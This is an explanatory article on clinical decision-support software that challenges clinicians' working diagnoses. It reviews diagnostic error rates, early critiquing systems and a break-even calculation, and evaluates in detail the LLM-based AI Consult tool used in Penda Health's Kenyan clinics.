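# Clinical decision support that challenges a clinician's working diagnosis

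## Working diagnoses, diagnostic error and what a software challenge is

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. Hospitals and clinics have used it for decades, mostly for alerts such as drug interaction warnings and reminders about overdue tests. A smaller group of systems deals with diagnosis, and some of these can issue a challenge, which is a message that the diagnosis already in the record may be wrong or incomplete. A correct challenge can help the clinician find a dangerous condition hours or days earlier, but a false challenge, made when the diagnosis was right, takes time and may lead the clinician to abandon a correct decision. Whether and when software should issue challenges therefore depends on how often clinicians err to begin with and how they respond to challenges.

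### How a working diagnosis forms, and why it can stick

Doctors rarely wait for certainty before they treat. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms and findings, and act on the most likely or most urgent one. This is the working diagnosis, and revising it is a normal part of the job. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, give practical reasons why a hospital's final diagnosis tends to be better than its first. Ward staff have days instead of hours, can phone the family doctor, get the results of slower tests, and see whether the patient gets better.

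For example, a patient might arrive with pleuritic pain (sharp chest pain that worsens on breathing in), a swollen leg and a fast pulse. The clinician records pneumonia and starts antibiotics. Pneumonia would explain the pain and the pulse but not the swollen leg. A clot in a leg vein would explain the swelling. If part of the clot has travelled to the arteries of the lung, the patient has a pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal and calls for anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing. Software with access to the patient's record suggests pulmonary embolism.

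In cases like this, two habits of thought keep a wrong diagnosis in place. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first diagnosis proposed, whether by a person or by software. A triage note reading "chest infection?" could be enough to cause this. Premature closure is ending the search before verifying the favoured diagnosis, for instance by never asking how long the leg has been swollen.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A Swiss patient had been prescribed an anticoagulant after earlier deep-vein clots, and doctors paused it because of a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient developed sharp pain on breathing in, then breathlessness, a fast pulse and fever. The team suspected pneumonia, but a chest X-ray showed no sign of it, and they chose to observe the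 patient. Later that day the patient fainted, and a scan found clots in both lungs. The history of clots, the paused drug and the X-ray result all preceded the collapse.

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure after the event, from sparse problem lists and similar evidence. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly by timing people as they read. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases each. Each case had three versions, with a distracting detail at the start, at the end or not included, and students were shown a version at random. In one case, a heavy drinker has cirrhosis, and the distracting detail is a past operation for prostate cancer, which could lead students to conclude wrongly that the cancer has returned. Distracted students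 should read faster if the detail makes them stop looking for other diagnoses, but slower if it makes them weigh two hypotheses against each other.

When the distraction came first, they read faster, with reading time falling from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word, but their mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly right answers. When the distraction came at the end, accuracy was 0.17 and reading time did not differ significantly from the plain version's.

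This fits premature closure, but the experiment has weaknesses, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The instructions told students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which comes close to telling them to settle on a diagnosis early. Faster reading could also mean that they were skimming for confirmation of a hypothesis they already held. The score of 0.27 without any distraction suggests that much of the difficulty was lack of knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues argue that doctors who know which findings distinguish similar diseases are much less prone to this kind of bias. If so, a message that only prompts a second look would help a clinician who knows those findings but stopped reading. It would do little for a clinician who doesn't know them and needs to be shown the distinguishing finding, which in this case is the one in the leg.

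Software designers had built on the theory well before anyone timed it. *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design* (Yuan, Finley and colleagues, 2013) describes a bedside tool for nurses in a Texas hospital. The tool prompts nurses to check every serious explanation for a new symptom, which is meant to counter premature closure, and displays estimated probabilities, which are meant to counter anchoring. Ten nurses completed all 30 simulated sessions, which took 111 seconds on average. The study showed that nurses could operate the tool, but not whether the prompts prevented any errors.

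### How often diagnoses are wrong

Published rates run from about 3% to about 15%, and a good part of the spread comes from method.

*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which pairs of general practitioners read the notes of 2,057 consultations in English general practice. The pairs agreed that the doctor had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 of them, or 4.3%. But roughly half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis to get wrong. Among the 924 in which both reviewers agreed about a new diagnosis (835 accurate, 89 missed), the share is 9.6%. Working alone, both reviewers saw a missed opportunity in only 35 of the 207 consultations where at least one of them did.

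Ackfeld and colleagues compared the emergency department's diagnosis with the discharge diagnosis for 515 patients admitted to a medical ward in Fribourg, Switzerland. The two differed in 10.1% of cases, excluding complications that arose in hospital and conditions that no one could reasonably have identified on arrival. The researchers call this a discrepancy rather than an error because a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake. Participation was voluntary, and five doctors supplied half of the cases. The study also bears on when to challenge a diagnosis, because the odds of a change rose by about 40% for each extra point of difficulty the doctor had assigned to the diagnosis on a five-point scale.

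American insurance claims give a much lower figure. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 302,837 hospital stays for ten dangerous conditions among people aged 65 and over. In 4.5% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the rate of such visits among comparable people on random dates, which left 3.2%. The figure was 4.0% for pulmonary embolism and 15.6% for spinal abscess. The method can be applied to large numbers of patients, but it involves no reading of records and cannot detect patients whom doctors kept in hospital under the wrong diagnosis. Lin and colleagues also criticise the best-known American estimate, a federal agency's figure of 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency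 patients a year, because it extrapolates from four small studies done in other countries.

On medical wards the rates are higher still. Marx and colleagues had two internists review 347 stays at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 15%. About four in five of those errors did some harm, so roughly 12% of all patients were harmed. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, estimated that 7.2% of stays at a Boston teaching hospital involved a harmful error. They reviewed 675 stays, oversampling high-risk ones, and weighted the results to represent all 9,147. Of the harmful errors they found, 62% were delays, meaning the correct diagnosis was made late. The Swiss figure of 15% matches the one in the OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety*, which estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong.

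The Swiss ward study also provides the most useful evidence on causes. In 40 of the 52 patients with an error (77%), the doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis or had considered it late, and in half they had given too much weight to a competing one. A message that names the condition doctors have not considered would directly address that failure. It would not be a complete remedy, since the reviewers counted between six and seven contributing factors per error, including late tests and neglected examination findings, and they had the benefit of hindsight.

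The reviewers' disagreements also matter for judging software, because measuring how often its challenges are right requires first deciding which diagnoses were wrong. Trained doctors often disagree about that, even when they have the full record.

### Four ways for software to respond to a recorded diagnosis

Systems that vendors and researchers describe in much the same words can behave very differently once a clinician has typed "pneumonia".

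| Behaviour | What sets it off | What the clinician sees in the example | Is it a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when asked | The clinician's question | A reply to "what else could this be?" that mentions pulmonary embolism | Only if the reply disputes pneumonia |
| Listing alternatives | The clinician enters findings or opens a panel | A ranked list with pneumonia and pulmonary embolism both on it | No |
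| Flagging a mismatch | The recorded diagnosis does not fit the rest of the record | "Pneumonia does not explain the swollen leg. Consider pulmonary embolism." | Yes |
| Stating that the diagnosis is probably wrong | The record favours another diagnosis | "Pulmonary embolism is more likely than pneumonia." | Yes |

A diagnosis checker is software that compares the recorded diagnosis with the rest of the record and issues a challenge when the two do not fit. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on the clinician having doubts, since a clinician who has stopped considering other diagnoses too early sees no reason to ask for help.

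Flagging a finding that doesn't fit the working diagnosis is a weaker claim than saying the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the patient has pneumonia, and the leg is swollen from an old knee injury. The flag is accurate, since pneumonia does not explain the swelling. It still counts as a false challenge, because the working diagnosis was right and the clinician had to stop and deal with the flag.

A checker can leave a note at the side of the screen or use an interruptive alert, a message the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians may overlook a note, but frequent interruptions can lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many unhelpful ones. Clinicians may also rely too much on the software, which is called automation bias. They may follow its wrong advice or miss problems it did not flag. For example, a clinician with a checker running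 may take the absence of any note or alert as a sign that the diagnosis is sound.

### From critiquing systems to language models

The idea of software that reacts to a doctor's own decision is more than forty years old. Most medical programs in the early 1980s followed what van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, calls the consultation model, in which the program collects data, asks questions and produces advice. In the critiquing model, the doctor also submits their intended decision, and the program either agrees or suggests an alternative.

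Perry Miller's ATTENDING was an early and influential critiquing program. An anaesthetist described a plan for putting a patient to sleep, and the program discussed the plan's risks and its trade-offs against other plans. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) reports its experimental use in teaching trainee anaesthetists and argues that critiquing has social and legal advantages over programs that in effect tell a physician how to practise. *ATTENDING*, a journal paper on the same system, suggests that clinicians might also find critiquing more acceptable. These arguments for the design were made before there was much evidence on how doctors respond to a critique. A grant summary on Grantome describes sister programs for mechanical ventilation and high blood pressure.

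ATTENDING needed the doctor to enter the plan, but HyperCritic, the system in van der Lei's thesis, used only what general practitioners' computerised records already held. It commented on their treatment of high blood pressure without asking them any questions, so it had to guess at their intentions. A human critic has to reconstruct what the treating doctor was trying to achieve, and records kept for other purposes may not include that information. Van der Lei asked whether doctors could expect continuous monitoring like pilots of modern jets, or would first have to change how they keep records. The same difficulty arises for a diagnosis checker when "pneumonia" is in the record because the form required an entry and the clinician is already thinking of a scan for embolism.

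All of these programs criticised treatment, and the approach is still used for that purpose. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* presents DiscovErr, which reviews diabetes care; two specialists both judged 89% of its comments important. Treatment is easier to criticise than diagnosis because guidelines often state what a doctor should do for a patient with a known disease, but none states which disease an individual patient has.

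INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, scored diseases partly by how strongly each finding suggested them. DXplain followed in Boston in the 1980s, and Isabel, at first for children's diseases, in 1999. These programs, called differential diagnosis generators, list possible conditions for the findings a clinician enters. Isabel was tested in this form in a trial in Swiss emergency departments. Such programs are poorly suited to challenging a working diagnosis because the clinician has to suspect a problem, open the program and describe the patient, which an over-confident clinician does not do.

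A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read clinical notes and write advice, removes much of that work. It can read the nurse's remark about the leg however it was worded, compare it with the recorded diagnosis and explain the mismatch in a sentence. Diagnostic ability is no longer the obvious obstacle either. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the study has passed peer review and that the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs. But the study used hard cases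 in a controlled simulation. Most patients with a recorded pneumonia are not hard cases, and a checker would have to stay silent for nearly all of them. Comparing software with doctors also doesn't show what doctors do when the software disagrees with them.

### The arithmetic of a challenge

A short calculation puts these pieces together. It uses five quantities:

- e, the error rate: the share of working diagnoses that are wrong
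- s, the share of wrong diagnoses that the software challenges
- f, the share of right diagnoses that it challenges falsely
- a, the uptake of right challenges
- b, the uptake of false challenges

Uptake is the share of challenges after which the clinician changes the decision. Wrong diagnoses put right are a gain and right diagnoses abandoned are a loss, so per 1,000 diagnoses:

net corrections = 1000 × [e·s·a − (1 − e)·f·b]

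Suppose, for illustration, that a checker challenges 60% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, and that clinicians change their diagnosis after half of the challenges to wrong diagnoses and a tenth of the challenges to right ones. The table shows the results in two clinics, one where 10% of diagnoses are wrong and one where 3% are.

| Per 1,000 diagnoses | e = 10% | e = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 30 |
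| Right challenges | 60 | 18 |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 30 | 9 |
| False challenges | 90 | 97 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned | 9 | 9.7 |
| **Net corrections** | **+21** | **−0.7** |
| Share of challenges that are right | 40% | 16% |

The software and the clinicians are the same in each column. Where errors are rarer, there are fewer for the tool to find and more correct diagnoses for it to disturb, so it does slightly more harm than good. With these values, its benefits and harms are equal at an error rate of about 3.2%.

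Clinicians' behaviour can matter as much as the error rate. In the first clinic, the benefit disappears if clinicians give in to a third of false challenges instead of a tenth. In the second, halving the false challenges turns the small loss into a gain of about four.

Published error rates cannot be used directly in the formula. The 3.2% that Lin and colleagues report happens to equal the break-even point, but it is the share of patients who turned out to have a dangerous condition and had recently been sent home by an emergency department. A checker needs the share of patients with recorded pneumonia who have something else. The Fribourg figure of 10.1% is closer to this, but it covers all diagnoses together. The error rate is surely far higher for recorded pneumonia with a swollen leg than for recorded pneumonia in general, so limiting challenges to patients with a swollen leg in effect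 raises e.

The formula also treats all errors as equal. Missing a pulmonary embolism can kill the patient, while wrongly suspecting one for a few hours usually does not, so a tool with a slightly negative count could still be worth having for that pair of diagnoses. The formula doesn't account for what replaces the clinician's original diagnosis either. Marx and colleagues describe a patient with fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg whose doctors diagnosed a skin infection, then attributed the patient's worsening condition to a suspected pulmonary embolism. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of deep tissue that needs surgery. If software had suggested embolism, it would have been credited with a right challenge because the first diagnosis was wrong, even though the suggestion would have led the doctors further from the correct one.

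Added tests are not counted either. If a clinician orders a scan after a false challenge, finds no clot and goes back to treating pneumonia, the case counts as zero, even though the patient was exposed to radiation and had to wait. Lin and colleagues cite work that accepts a miss rate of just under 2% for pulmonary embolism because testing to find the rest would do more harm than it prevented. They also note that efforts to catch more spinal abscesses led to more tests without better accuracy.

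Challenges also take clinicians' time. The checker in the first clinic issues 150 challenges per 1,000 diagnoses. At a minute each, these take two and a half hours and produce 21 net corrections, or one about every seven minutes, which many hospitals would consider a good use of time. In the second clinic, challenges take nearly two hours and produce no net corrections. Clinicians there may well stop reading them after learning that five in six are false, which would also reduce a, the uptake of right challenges.

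## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: warnings when the record looks wrong

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Since January 2025, its electronic record has included an automatic version of a tool called AI Consult, which reads entries as clinicians make them and interrupts when something looks seriously wrong, such as missing vital signs, an unsafe prescription, or a diagnosis that does not fit the findings. Most of its users are clinical officers, who treat patients of every age and have three years of training plus a supervised year instead of a medical degree. Two studies covering nearly 49,000 visits have compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

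### How the tool reviews a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews the record each time a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on. The fields are the presenting complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. The record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that describe Penda's setting, summarise local guidelines and give examples of entries that deserve each level of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

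Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, appears as a pop-up that interrupts the clinician. After acknowledging it, the clinician can leave the entry as it is or change it, which triggers another review. This tiered alert system reserves interruptions for the most serious problems to try to avoid alert fatigue.

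OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a challenge in the strict sense. A clinician had diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a patient who was vomiting. The blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells, and the tool flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia. It recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and considering iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

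OpenAI presents this as a success, and the anaemia did need attention. But the final record lists no iron tests, so the clinician seems to have recorded a suggested possibility as the diagnosis. The patient tested negative for group A streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of tonsillitis, but the published output contained no warning about the bacterial diagnosis, which stayed in the record.

The tool can compare only what the clinician has typed. If the clinician treating the patient for "pneumonia" never recorded the swollen leg, the tool would find no mismatch.

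### From a button to automatic review

The first version, launched in February 2024, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, tracked its use across 258,106 visits and gathered the views of 42 staff. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months, and 99.5% of the ratings clinicians gave its answers were positive. But many clinicians reserved it for cases they already found difficult and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians' overconfidence will limit the usefulness of a tool that runs only on request. Differential diagnosis generators have the same weakness, and using a language model did not remove it.

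Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run on every visit, and its developers had to decide when it should show warnings. They first considered running the review when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, Korom and colleagues explain, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and taking it back was awkward. Reviewing each field as the clinician left it allowed warnings to appear while the plan was still easy to change. It also created a bug in which acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which could trigger a review of a half-written note and then another red alert.

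Setting the thresholds took just as much work. Early versions issued red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to flag but that Penda's clinicians could not realistically fill at every visit. The team relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It also had to stop the tool from asking for children's blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure. The team made all these changes by rewriting the instructions and examples given to the model, so the rate of false challenges could differ at a hospital that used the same model with different instructions.

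Delay mattered because clinicians can easily dismiss a warning that arrives after they have moved on. Responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda valued speed over the better performance of slower reasoning models on hard questions. The green tick also addressed delay, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

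### The 2025 rollout study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579; the larger figure looks like a typo.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them Kenyan, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March, after a one-month run-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

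That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the raters found such errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. Both rates are far above the 4.3% of consultations in which reviewers of English general practice agreed on a missed opportunity. The difference in training may explain some of the gap. The definition of an error also explains some of it, because a Kenyan visit could count as an error if the clinician left out a relevant second diagnosis, such as anaemia, even if the main one was right.

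The raters also agreed with each other only modestly about which diagnoses were wrong, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. The raters may also have favoured fuller notes, which is a more serious worry. They saw only what clinicians had written, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may only reflect fuller notes.

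Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last review of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% both in the group that saw the warnings and in the group whose reviews ran silently. So clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them, even though Penda's staff had checked the alerts and found most of them to be good.

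Penda responded with a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers explained real cases where a red alert had improved care, and clinicians received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% in the first month, which was too small to distinguish from chance, to 16% during the campaign. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable in the meantime, so the improvement can't be attributed to coaching alone. The 10% of clinicians who left the most alerts in red slipped back towards the end.

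Clinicians also began to trigger fewer warnings. With the tool, the share of visits whose first review in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%. Without it, the share stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that clinicians were learning, and they also found a fall when they looked at treatment alone. Some of what clinicians learned may have been how to write notes that don't trigger warnings, especially once Penda was ranking them on this.

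The colours did track the raters' judgements, as the error rates for each final colour show.

| Final output | How it appears | Diagnosis rated an error | Treatment rated an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | Optional bell | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | Pop-up | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Diagnoses left in red were more than twice as likely to be errors as those marked green, but the raters saw no significant error in just over half of the diagnoses left in red. Some of those clinicians may have overruled the alert for good reason, so this figure is not the share of all red alerts that were false. The green ticks are more troubling because the raters considered one in five of the diagnoses marked green wrong or seriously incomplete, and a clinician inclined to automation bias could read the tick as confirmation. For tests, error rates were about 30% whichever colour appeared,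 so the colours gave no useful information.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. That is roughly an extra hour of clinicians' time for each diagnostic error avoided, although the same hour also prevented errors in treatment and history-taking.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, selected the physician raters and advised on the tool's development. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, ten at Penda and one for Nairobi County. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which guards against favouritism, but every organisation that designed the comparison had an interest in its result.

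### Two deaths and the alerts that preceded them

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Two of these patients died.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The software logged several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them because the clinician was in the comparison group. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. This clinician had the tool, which issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The infant died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably and the system did not yet record acknowledgements.

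Korom and colleagues write that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases, and that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. The evidence from the deaths is weaker than this suggests, because one clinician had no alerts to ignore and the other may not have had any on the screen. Red alerts also appeared in nearly half of all visits at first, so many patients who came to harm would have had one in their record by chance. These two cases are more persuasive because the alerts named the right organs. The infant's case also shows why a hospital should log whether a warning reached the screen, since otherwise it cannot tell a clinician's mistake from a software fault.

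Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports, the tool missed a problem

 such as a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a drug unsafe in early pregnancy or an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. In three others, no warning could have made a difference because the record held too little information or the patient left too soon.

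### The randomised trial

The next study began four days after the rollout period ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

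The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Callers followed up by telephone on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

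Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

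Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the two comparisons point in opposite directions, but the most likely reason is the mix of clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, and each patient belonged to their clinician's group, so the clinics were unevenly represented. The busy Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics where the tool group was concentrated, its raw total would look bad even if the tool worked well. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

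| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 18 of 600 fail (3%) | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |
| Without the tool | 12 of 300 fail (4%) | 7 of 700 fail (1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures favour working without it because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it relies mainly on comparisons between patients of the same clinic. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

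The trial showed no sign that the tool was dangerous. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The extra consultation time seen in the rollout study also largely disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

The results on decision quality agreed with those of the earlier study. Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). Treatment plans improved by about the same amount.

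### What clinicians did with red alerts

The physicians in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest.

The 91.8% figure can't be read as the share of challenges that were right, because advice can be sensible even when the working diagnosis is correct, such as advice to record a missing pulse. This is probably one reason the figure is so much higher than the 46% of red-marked diagnoses that raters in the rollout study considered wrong. Neither study separates alerts that disputed a diagnosis from other alerts, so the share of false challenges is unknown.

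Clinicians followed the advice fully after 19.5% of the alerts, partly after 57.3% and not at all after 23.2%. The reviewers judged that 71.6% of the responses were not clinically justified. The trial's flow diagram suggests that clinicians were less careless about serious warnings than this figure alone implies.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
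| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

Two thirds of the "unjustified" responses came from clinicians who had acted on part of the advice. One alert can contain several recommendations. In the anaemia example, the tool suggested revising the diagnosis, looking for causes, considering iron tests and changing the treatment plan. A clinician who did only some of these things would presumably count as having partly followed the advice.

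The reviewers also seem to have thought clinicians ought to follow good advice. Clinicians fully followed advice that the panel rated safe 180 times, and the panel called 180 of the full responses justified. Clinicians rejected safe or neutral advice 215 times, and the panel called 214 rejections unjustified. The diagram does not trace individual alerts, but such closely matching totals suggest that the panel rarely, if ever, accepted a clinician's reason for declining sound advice.

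Clinicians described such reasons in the rollout study's survey. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. Others said that some recommended drugs were not available locally. A reviewer working from the notes has to guess what the clinician was trying to do, as van der Lei's critiquing program did. The 71.6% is better understood as the share of responses that fell short of what the panel thought ideal.

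The same diagram shows that clinicians acted at least partly on 60% of the unsafe advice (25 of 42 alerts), compared with 78% of the safe advice (712 of 918). The figure for unsafe advice is imprecise because there were only 42 such alerts.

In an earlier study of the on-request version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The physicians judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and that clinicians had acted on it fully or partly in 67 of those visits (58%), but clinicians took up only 22% of the advice that would have made the patient safer. Penda's follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had led to an adverse outcome.

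The comparison suggesting that clinicians were more than twice as willing to accept bad advice as good is weaker than it looks. If they really were, a checker would need to be almost always right to be worth having. But in a later audit of the cases rated as major concerns, the researchers found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician adopts that kind of harmful advice by changing nothing, whereas adopting beneficial advice means admitting a mistake and rewriting the plan. One evaluator also accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. The results do show that a model can do damage by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, even if it never challenges the clinician.

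The review also found errors that could lead to false challenges. The model read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as female genital circumcision. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, though that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Penda's audit of 100 outputs from the same version had found no unsafe ones. If 7.8% of outputs were truly unsafe, that would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 such audits, so the company's staff and the outside physicians must have applied different standards.

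### Better decisions without a detected benefit to patients

Both studies found that diagnoses made with the tool were rated better, but neither found a clear improvement in patients' health. In the rollout study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better about a week after the visit. That difference could easily be chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. The trial collected far more complete data but still could not establish whether the tool improved patients' health. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, issued a press notice titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

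One explanation is that patients did benefit, but too few of them for the trial to detect it. The researchers had assumed that the tool would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected, but the comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. With the same assumptions otherwise, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients to detect the 23% reduction they estimated. Two independent academics contracted by the trial's sponsor ran simulations suggesting that a trial looking only at deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000.

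As a rough calculation, suppose that every treatment failure resulted from a diagnostic error, and that the tool prevented 16% of these errors, as in the rollout study. Failures would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, an odds ratio of 0.84. That is well inside the trial's confidence interval, but so is 1, which would mean no effect. The result is therefore compatible with both the largest benefit that better diagnoses could bring and no benefit.

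The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Its clinicians had been able to use the first version since 2024, and some may have had the automatic version during the rollout. They shared clinics with colleagues who were using it, and Penda already audited their work regularly. All of this would shrink the difference between the groups.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which would raise a reviewer's opinion of the visit without changing the patient's care. The trial found little difference when it counted specific actions instead of rating notes. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition, and they prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as those without it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared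 with 4 cents for running the model. This was a real change in behaviour, but clinicians could have prescribed cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer.

Better diagnosis may not produce measurably better outcomes within 14 days. Most primary care patients recover even if the recorded diagnosis is wrong, which is how raters could find diagnostic errors in about a third of visits while treatment failed in one in fifty. The benefits of finding anaemia or diabetes may not appear for years. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medication (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the drugs they came for.

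Better measurement would help with some of these problems. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated an LLM tool at two Nigerian clinics using on-site physicians and laboratory tests, so they could check diagnoses without depending on how well the health worker writes. A narrower tool would also be easier to judge. AI Consult comments on everything, so results for any single disease can't show whether it works. A checker that questioned only recorded pneumonia in patients with signs of a clot could be judged by counting the pulmonary embolisms clinicians found late and the patients who had unnecessary scans.

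## Isabel in Swiss emergency departments: a list of alternatives

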